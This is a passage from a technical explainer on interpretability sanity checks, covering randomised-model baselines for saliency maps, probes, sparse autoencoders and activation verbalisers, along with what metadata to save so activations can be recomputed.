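To make that comparison possible, a researcher needs to save more than the activations:

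| Information to save | Problem it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Model name, commit and weight format | Changed revision or quantised copy |
| Tokeniser version and its BOS, padding and truncation settings | Shifted or missing tokens |
| Versions of the model library, inference engine and CUDA | Changed outputs after an update |
| GPU type, number of GPUs, attention routine and batch size | Differences in rounding |
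| Precision of the computation and of the saved file | Lost detail or overflow |
| Hook point and any processing of the weights | Wrong layer or scale |
| Token IDs and attention mask for each row | Different text or position |
| Data set revision and an ID that links each row to its label | Shuffled or filtered rows |
| A few activations to recompute | Any mismatch large enough to measure |

The file format alone doesn't show the precision of the computation. Khatri, for example, converted all activations to float32 before saving them, including those from 16-bit runs. The saved file may also be incomplete, so its contents are worth checking. The MURANO library skips values that it has no routine for saving, and according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it warns about only some of them.

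Saving token IDs is especially important for generated text, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer. With the IDs, a researcher can feed the original text back into the model. Khatri had not saved them and had to work them out from stored logits, which existed for only four positions per text, so Khatri could not detect differences at other positions. Khatri thinks such differences are the most likely reason that some verdicts changed even where the tokens seemed to match.

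Cankaya suggests checking the recomputation by saving a hash, a short code calculated from the data, of one activation deep in the network. A matching hash is strong evidence that the whole computation was identical. But a difference in a single bit changes the hash, so a mismatch can result from either harmless rounding or a serious mistake. *TOPLOC* (2025), a method for verifying model runs on other people's computers, instead saves the 128 largest values of the last hidden layer for every 32 generated tokens. Its tests covered different GPUs and attention routines. Such a small sample is also practical for researchers who can't publish a cache of several hundred gigabytes.

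The relative distance can help identify the cause of a mismatch. Khatri found that, at the last prompt token, changing the batch size typically causes a difference of 0.5 to 1.3% in bfloat16 but less than 0.2% in float16. A CUDA update can cause a difference of up to 5%. If a layer adds a vector 30% as long as the residual stream, an off-by-one layer error gives a distance of about 30%. Confusing the base and fine-tuned Mistral models from the earlier SAE experiment would give about 28% if their activations have equal lengths. In Khatri's data, activations from different tokens were about 100% apart at the third block.

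These comparisons should leave out position 0. In many models, its activation is nearly the same for every text, so even a row from the wrong text could pass.

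## Do explanations change when the model's weights are randomised?

The randomised-model baseline tests whether a conclusion depends on anything the network learned. If the analysis gives the same answer for a network with random weights, that answer is not evidence about what the network learned. Comparing stored activations with fresh ones can't test this, because it only shows whether the pipeline still records the same numbers.

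If an analysis gives a different answer when the model's weights are randomised, it depends on the weights in some way, but it could still describe them wrongly. For example, a program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern of colours would pass this test, and a probe on the wrong layer of a trained network could pass it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

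Researchers randomise networks in several ways, and each leaves something different intact:

| Randomised part | What stays the same | What an unchanged result does not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and input | Anything the network learned |
| Layer after layer, from the output down | Learned weights in the lower layers | The layers randomised so far |
| One layer only | All other layers | That layer's learned weights |
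| Order of the weights within a layer | The weights' values | How training arranged them |
| Training labels, followed by retraining | Architecture, images and training method | The link between images and labels |

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also lists randomising layers in the reverse order, from the input up. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes shuffling a layer's weights as an alternative to drawing new ones. If a result survives shuffling but not new weights, it may depend only on how large the weights are. Random labels are a different kind of test, because the retrained network still learns, by memorising the arbitrary label given to each image.

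### The saliency maps that barely changed

The test became widely known through Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They applied it to methods that score each pixel of an image by its importance for a classifier's decision:

- **Gradient** measures how much the score for a class would change if a pixel changed slightly.
- **Gradient × input** multiplies that number by the pixel's value.
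- **Integrated Gradients** averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually a black image, to the real one, and multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- **SmoothGrad** averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.
- **Guided backpropagation** computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever the calculation passes back through a ReLU.
- **GradCAM** makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and **Guided GradCAM** multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map.

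The main experiment used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random values one block at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each step with the originals. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on pictures of clothing.

The gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM maps did not, even when the whole network was random. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks were randomised, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were soon unrelated to the original ones.

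The verdict already depended partly on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard score for comparing images, GradCAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

For the random-label test, the researchers trained networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps again changed. The guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only that map could easily accept it as an explanation.

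A random network can produce such sensible pictures because its architecture already responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a patch of uniform colour, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs and the edge stands out, whatever the weights are. Methods that multiply by the input also show the object because even random numbers multiplied by a picture of a white digit on black give a speckled picture of the digit.

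### Black pixels and missing signs

An earlier version of the study counted Integrated Gradients among the insensitive methods. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods...*, tracing that result on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

The first concerned black pixels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero for any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. The earlier study had compared the absolute values of the scores by Spearman correlation, which measures whether two maps rank the pixels in the same order. If a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, the correlation is about

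3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

For z = 0.8, this gives 0.98, so two maps with nothing in common except the black background look almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since two random vectors multiplied by the same image had a correlation of 0.42.

The second choice was to use absolute values. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero, even with the black pixels included. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlation with and without absolute values, so Integrated Gradients appears there as a mixed case. The false similarity came from the comparison step, so the test of interpretability methods itself contained a silent error.

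Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, examined the effect of the multiplication separately. On Inception, leaving it out of Integrated Gradients roughly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation. On a BERT model they had trained to classify film reviews, both versions changed so much that the median similarity was close to zero. A word's score is the sum of terms for each number in its embedding. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so the outline of the input disappears. A method that fails the randomisation test on photographs may therefore pass it on text.

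### Is the picture too easy?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection. A trained network's map of an MNIST image should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then be similar even for a method that depends on the weights.

They built tasks in which the right answer differs from the most visible object. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object equally well for the trained networks, and their maps looked different from those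 of a random network.

This shows that guided backpropagation depends at least partly on the weights. The result is less useful for ordinary photographs of a single object, where a viewer still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, so their results do not measure how strongly each method depends on the weights. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both passed on their tasks.

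### Noise that passes and layers that survive

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a conflict between two tests. In an occlusion test, researchers blur the pixels that a method scores highest and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did much better than the gradient methods on this test, but worse under randomisation. LRP divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn.

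Binder and colleagues explain part of the conflict by the formula for SSIM. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps in a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, the factor is then 0.005, compared with 1 for identical maps. Pure noise therefore passes the test almost perfectly, though it explains nothing. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

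The other part of the explanation is that a network keeps some of its behaviour when only its upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Large activations from the lower layers also tend to dominate the output of later layers. Suppose a neuron puts random weights on two groups with the same number of activations, and the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in the other. If the large group's contribution is positive, the small group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

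Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, preserve even more. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier with skip connections, and found that its class scores still correlated with the original ones. When randomisation hardly changes the network, an explanation map that stays nearly the same is still a fair description of it.

Binder and several co-authors had helped develop LRP, and Sundararajan and Taly had helped develop Integrated Gradients, so both groups had an interest in the outcome. Anyone can check their arithmetic, however. The argument about surviving layers does not apply once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation still showed no change at that stage. The argument about noise explains why gradient methods score so well, but not why the guided maps stayed the same.

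### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes. One averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. This narrowed the largest gap in SSIM between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

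The other repair does not compare maps directly. It measures the entropy ξ of each map's scores, which is higher when they are spread more evenly over many values, and calculates

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

A positive result means the map became more disordered when the whole network was randomised. This version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the original order. The new order is hard to accept as correct, because in some settings GradCAM and SmoothGrad ranked below a map of random numbers, though by small margins.

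Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether each gave stable scores after slight disturbances and different scores after severe ones. The original test never came first in 16 comparisons. But no version scored above 0.74 out of 1, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Recent papers still use randomisation, and their results still depend on which similarity score is used. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image model and found a cosine similarity of 0.963 between the maps before and after, which suggests almost no change. Yet the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found the opposite pattern for a variant of LRP. The ranking of pixels stayed almost identical, while SSIM fell to about 0.5. That study randomised only the last three layers, so some similarity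 would be expected. *Playing the network backward* (2026) follows the criticism more closely by reporting results for a fully random network and leaving out SSIM.

The critics accept the basic idea that an explanation should change when the weights do. Binder and colleagues say that researchers should use the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tested, including guided backpropagation, passed by that standard.

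Whether guided backpropagation passes depends on how much change a user needs. It evidently responds to the weights a little. The response is clear on specially designed tasks, but on ordinary photographs it is often too small to help someone debug a classifier. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) traces the problem to the way such methods alter the backward calculation, and finds that methods that use the true gradient do not have it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the altered maps show which information from the input the network used, and that people misread them as importance scores. If so, this misreading explains some of the failures.

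### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

The same problem affects research on language models, where the results are usually numbers instead of pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) compares it to a well-known demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond.

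The analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. According to the abstract of the salmon study, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a typical scan divides the brain into 130,000 small volumes. If noise alone passes each test one time in a thousand, about 130 volumes will seem active by chance.

In their own demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with entirely random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions in which these averages vary most, correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

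Multiple testing can explain some of the correlations, because a researcher who tries many components will find a few that match the labels by luck. It does not explain the probe's performance, which Méloux and colleagues measured on sentences not used in training, so the random network must have contained real information about sentiment.

### Why a random network supports a good probe

The output of a BERT model with random weights still contains information from the text, because the model gives each token in its vocabulary a random vector and uses that same vector every time the token occurs. The starting vector for "wonderful" is therefore the same in every review, apart from what the model adds for its position. Averaging over a sentence gives a mixture of the vectors of its words.

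A linear probe can separate this mixture because random vectors with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. With 768 numbers each, their cosine similarity is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04. Suppose every word vector has length 1, and the probe's weights are the sum of the vectors for ten positive words minus the sum for ten negative words. Its score for one of the positive words is then about 1, for a negative word about −1, and for any other word about 0, with a typical error of

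√(20/768) ≈ 0.16

The probe is in effect counting positive and negative words. It learns from the labels which words go with good reviews, and the network only provides a fixed encoding of the words.

Random layers do not erase this code, because part of the starting vector survives in the residual stream. The attention blocks also mix in information from other words, but averaging over the sentence combines the words anyway. Probes can identify parts of speech for a similar reason, since recognising a word such as "the" or "quickly" is usually enough to tell its part of speech. Méloux and colleagues point out that probing studies from 2018 and 2019 had already found surprisingly high accuracy on random networks.

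A probe's accuracy on a trained network should be compared with its accuracy on random networks, not with guessing. If a probe scores 85% on the trained model and 78% on random ones, at most the extra seven points are evidence about training, and even those do not show that the model uses the information. Good accuracy on random networks does not mean that the trained network lacks the property.

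### Testing a finding against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. They run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random networks, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from 20 networks with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

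The third experiment repeated a study of whether language models represent where places are. The researchers trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations for place names. For the baseline, they kept the learned embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks, to show what the blocks had added. The embeddings alone held some information about location, but probes on the final layers of the trained model did better than the random baseline. The test can therefore reject weak findings without rejecting every finding.

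The sentiment result is weaker evidence against BERT than it seems. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so p falls below the usual 0.05 threshold only if the trained network beats all of them. If even one matches it, p rises to 0.095. The trained network's advantage also grew in the later layers, which suggests it had learned something about sentiment.

Twenty networks are also too few to correct for multiple testing, the step missing from the salmon analysis. The simplest correction for a 12-layer model divides the threshold by 12, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks.

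The choice of what to randomise also matters. Méloux and colleagues mention shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations as alternatives to random weights. Shuffled labels test only whether a probe does better than guessing, and a probe on the untrained BERT can do that. Rotating all the activations in the same way makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match. Rotation is more useful for testing a claim about individual neurons, since it mixes them together.

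Méloux and colleagues call the random baseline "a very low bar". They also cite studies that found plausible explanations in random networks using sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They think researchers should treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they consider, and how they measure errors. They would then report the estimate's uncertainty, as clinical trials do with confidence intervals.

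For example, a researcher might look for the smallest circuit that lets GPT-2 name the person who receives the milk. The questions could be how the model's answer changes when particular attention heads are disabled, and the error could be the difference between the circuit's prediction and the actual result. If the model has two routes to the answer, two circuits may fit equally well. Comparing them with a random network would not help the researcher choose, since both could easily beat it. Méloux and colleagues would have the researcher report both circuits or ask further questions that distinguish them. So far they have tried only the comparison with random networks, and only on probes.

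## Do sparse autoencoders and automatic descriptions pass the randomised-model test?

In 2023, Anthropic researchers ran a randomised-model baseline in one of the first studies to train an SAE on a language model. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of this SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. The SAE for the trained model had broader features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. The researchers concluded that training had given the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

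They reached this conclusion by reading the features. Later SAEs often had far too many features to read, so researchers came to rely on automatic scores, which are much less reliable than reading for distinguishing a trained model from a random one.

### Similar scores for trained and random models

In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) published *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model:

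| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | From before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each learned matrix | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, except for the output matrix | Learned |
| Control | Learned | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

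In the control, "small" has a different vector each time it appears, so an SAE has no consistent pattern to find.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated them. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then used each description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

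The random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and much better than the control. Variance explained was also broadly similar. Heap and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the dictionary size or, for two of the models, trained the SAEs on ten times as much text. Reconstruction loss isn't a decisive test here, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

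The features look less impressive than the scores. One from layer 24 of a randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "tasks", and its description mentioned tasks, responsibilities and jobs. Another, from layer 20, was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These examples have only a string of letters in common, but Llama described the feature in abstract terms, as responding to "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

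Random networks produce such features for the same reason that an untrained BERT supports a good probe, which is that they preserve the identity of each token. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions f, each multiplied by an amount z. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W gives

W(z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …) = z₁(Wf₁) + z₂(Wf₂) + …

The directions change, but the sum has the same few parts in the same amounts, so an SAE can learn the new directions instead. The SAEs also had plenty of room for single-token features. Each had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For Pythia-410M, that gives 65,536 features, more than the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

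Real layers do more than multiply matrices. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network could even make its inputs easier to describe with a few features. They left open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of the text or add structure of their own.

### A narrower claim

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the models. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens:

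H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activity in its top examples. A feature that responds only to the token "tasks" has an entropy H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if the features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random models.

In Pythia-6.9B, a random model's features usually scored worse the more tokens they responded to. The trained model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well. An average score hides this difference because single-word features are the easiest to describe. Other interpretability researchers had made the same objection to the first version of the paper, and they blamed the description pipeline rather than SAEs.

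*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* covers 3.5 million features in five models and reports that single-token features were concentrated in layer 0. A large share of them in a late layer would therefore be a warning sign, whatever the average score.

The first version of Heap and colleagues' paper suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version accepted for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026 has a new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and says that the similarity holds "in many settings". It says that high average scores are not enough to show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, but explicitly does not claim that they find nothing more. The entropy results support this narrower claim better than the original one.

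### What SAEBench found

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran their own comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, before and after the model's training. The SAEs for the trained model did clearly better on most tests that use human labels, including sparse probing, which measures whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. Their auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher, even though the judge had to predict which texts activate a feature, a different test from fuzzing.

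The random model did better on one labelled test, which removes the features linked to one category and checks whether the probe for that category loses accuracy while the others keep theirs. Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding much from this result, because they designed SAEBench to compare SAEs for the same model. Probes on the raw activations were right 94% of the time for the trained model and 84% for the random one, so the changes in accuracy start from different levels.

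The same two figures show that concepts were easier to read from the trained model's activations than from the randomised model's, even before an SAE was applied. An SAE that merely passed on this information would also score higher on the trained model. The favourable results are therefore good evidence that training added something to the activations, but weaker evidence that the SAE divided them into the model's own concepts. Researchers can test the SAE itself by keeping the trained model and randomising part of the SAE.

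### Freezing part of the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in a study presented at ICML. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the direction that each active feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
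- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

According to the paper's summary, these baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test swaps feature values between two prompts, for example to change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

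No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. These are the results for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
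| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

"Match" overstates how well the frozen versions did. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen version. It was significantly better at probing in 21 of them and at editing in 20, although each test had only three runs per SAE. Still, the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is poor evidence that an SAE learned meaningful features.

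**Random directions can reconstruct a lot.** These SAEs had 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with about 160 active at a time. The closest of that many random directions to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.09, so it captures 0.8% of the vector's squared length. Choosing 160 directions one after another, each the best match for what remains, would capture roughly

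1 − 0.992¹⁶⁰ ≈ 72%

An SAE's encoder has to choose directions all at once and does worse, but it can explain about half the variance even if the directions aren't meaningful.

**The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random.** A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a learned direction. Its cosine similarity with a real feature could therefore reach 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in this space. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that it almost certainly can't reach a similarity of 0.8 with any particular feature, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, variance explained fell to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68.

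**A frozen decoder is also a weak test of descriptions.** Descriptions depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in both decoder baselines. Freezing the encoder is a more direct test. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7 for auto-interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training evidently improves the activation patterns that make features easy to describe.

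**A method that does nothing gets an editing score of 0.5.** The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, and a method that never changes anything gets 0 for the first and 1 for the second. At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are nearly equal because none of the methods edits the model much better than doing nothing.

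For one of the Llama 3 8B baselines, an SAE with a frozen decoder, the editing score alone would have given little reason to suspect a fault. The SAE explained none of the variance, and its probes scored exactly 0.500 in all three runs, so it had evidently stopped working. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

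When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and almost all of those were common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 43%.

Differences in how often features occur explain much of this gap. Korznikov and colleagues drew the frequencies from a range in which the most common feature occurs about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity and roughly the same share of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain a respectable share of the variance while missing over 90% of the features.

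Unequal frequencies are only part of the explanation. When all the features were equally common, the three weaker types still explained about 67% of the variance, and one of them recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable. But TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one. Success on artificial data may therefore not carry over to language models.

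Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs. Detailed published replies are hard to find, but a later study, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with full versions trained on 500 million. Even with little data, the SAEs came close to the full versions on reconstruction and sparse probing. But for one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a feature of the full version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million.

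Some of that mismatch would remain with any amount of data, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts also learn different features. The auto-interpretability results are harder to dismiss. When Ghosh and colleagues chose unusually varied activations instead of a random sample, reconstruction was generally worse, but the auto-interpretability score was higher in 79% of the comparisons.

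### Do descriptions add anything to the prompt?

Newer tools use a language model, often called a verbaliser, to translate activations directly into text, without a dictionary of features. A researcher might give the verbaliser the activations for a prompt about the United States and ask which currency the country uses. If it answers "dollar", it may have read this from the activations, or it may have recognised only the words "United States" in them and supplied the currency from its own training.

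Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with a simple baseline. They gave an ordinary copy of the same model the prompt and the question, but no activations. They compared it with Patchscopes, which inserts the activation of one token into a model without further training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about the activations of the whole prompt. These are the shares of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B:

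| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

LIT did better on the two questions about athletes, but on average it only matched a model that had never seen the activations. These questions therefore can't show whether LIT uses what the target model knows.

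Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the prompt to explain most of LIT's success.

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the verbaliser knowledge that the target model lacked. The verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge and wrongly attributed that knowledge to the target. This is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, especially if the verbaliser has more knowledge than the target.

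Similar doubts apply to activation oracles, which are verbalisers trained on a wider range of questions. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which introduced them, includes an informal test in which a model described the film "Her" and got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of them correctly. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well, so the researchers did not pursue the test. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still list invented answers and vagueness as problems, and say that oracles are hard to evaluate because they may just recover the text.

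A better test is to ask for something the text does not contain. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models that had learned a secret word through fine-tuning but never wrote it, so an ordinary model that sees only the text cannot read the word directly. An oracle also gives no indication of how sure it is, so they compared ways to estimate this. When the oracle answered freely, the best measure of its confidence was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. When an auditor could list the possible words in advance, it was better to have the oracle score each one.

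Checking whether samples agree helps identify a verbaliser's random guesses, but it may not catch its consistent mistakes. A verbaliser that has learned a false fact about the target could give the same wrong answer twenty times.

Natural language autoencoders have a related problem. They are trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation, so if the activation mostly encodes the prompt, a good paraphrase of the prompt could earn much of the reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes a standard way to evaluate these descriptions across models and training methods, and studies whether a richer reward would capture information the usual one misses.

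Nobody appears to have published the most direct randomised-model test of these tools, which is to train a verbaliser on a random network's activations. Such a network preserves token identities, so the verbaliser could probably recover many of the input words and answer factual questions about them. A good score would confirm that the questions don't require anything the target model learned.

### What each baseline supports

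The baselines answer different questions, so passing one does not make up for failing another:

| Baseline | If the result is no better than the baseline | If it is clearly better | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random model | The score is not evidence of anything the model learned | The score depends partly on the model's training | Whether the SAE found the model's own concepts |
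| SAE with a frozen decoder | The score does not require learned directions | Learned directions improve the score | Whether those directions are the right ones |
| SAE with a frozen encoder | The score does not require learned activation patterns | Learned patterns improve the score | Whether the model uses those patterns |
| Verbaliser without activations | The questions can't show that the tool reads more than the prompt | The activations, or the tool's extra training, helped | Which of the two helped |
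| Verbaliser asked for a secret the text lacks | The tool has not shown that it can read hidden knowledge | The tool can read at least this kind of secret | Whether it can read others, and when it is guessing |

Most of these studies compare averages, which reveal little about any one feature. Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature in GPT-2 small that seems to respond to repeated names, such as the second "John" in the sentence about the milk. A random model's SAE may have the same average score without containing any such feature. The researcher should use the same procedure to find that SAE's best repeated-name feature, then compare the two. If the random model's best candidate responds only to "John", while the trained model's feature responds to any name that occurs twice, the difference is good evidence that the pattern comes from training.

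Even that would not show that the model uses the feature. Anthropic's 2023 study tested whether the model used the features it found by switching them off. Switching off a feature that was active on Arabic script made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Patterns in the text could explain why the feature was active, because the SAE had learned only from activations in the middle of the model, but they could not explain the worse predictions, which depend on what the rest of the model does with the feature.

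## Which checks catch which errors?

Comparing a model with a random network can show that a finding depends on what the model learned, but researchers need other checks to show that the code read the right layer or word. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists the lack of sanity checks, such as tests with random models or scrambled labels, among the field's pitfalls. Researchers need to set the pass criterion for each check in advance, since it is easy to find reasons to accept a result afterwards.

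### Parity tests

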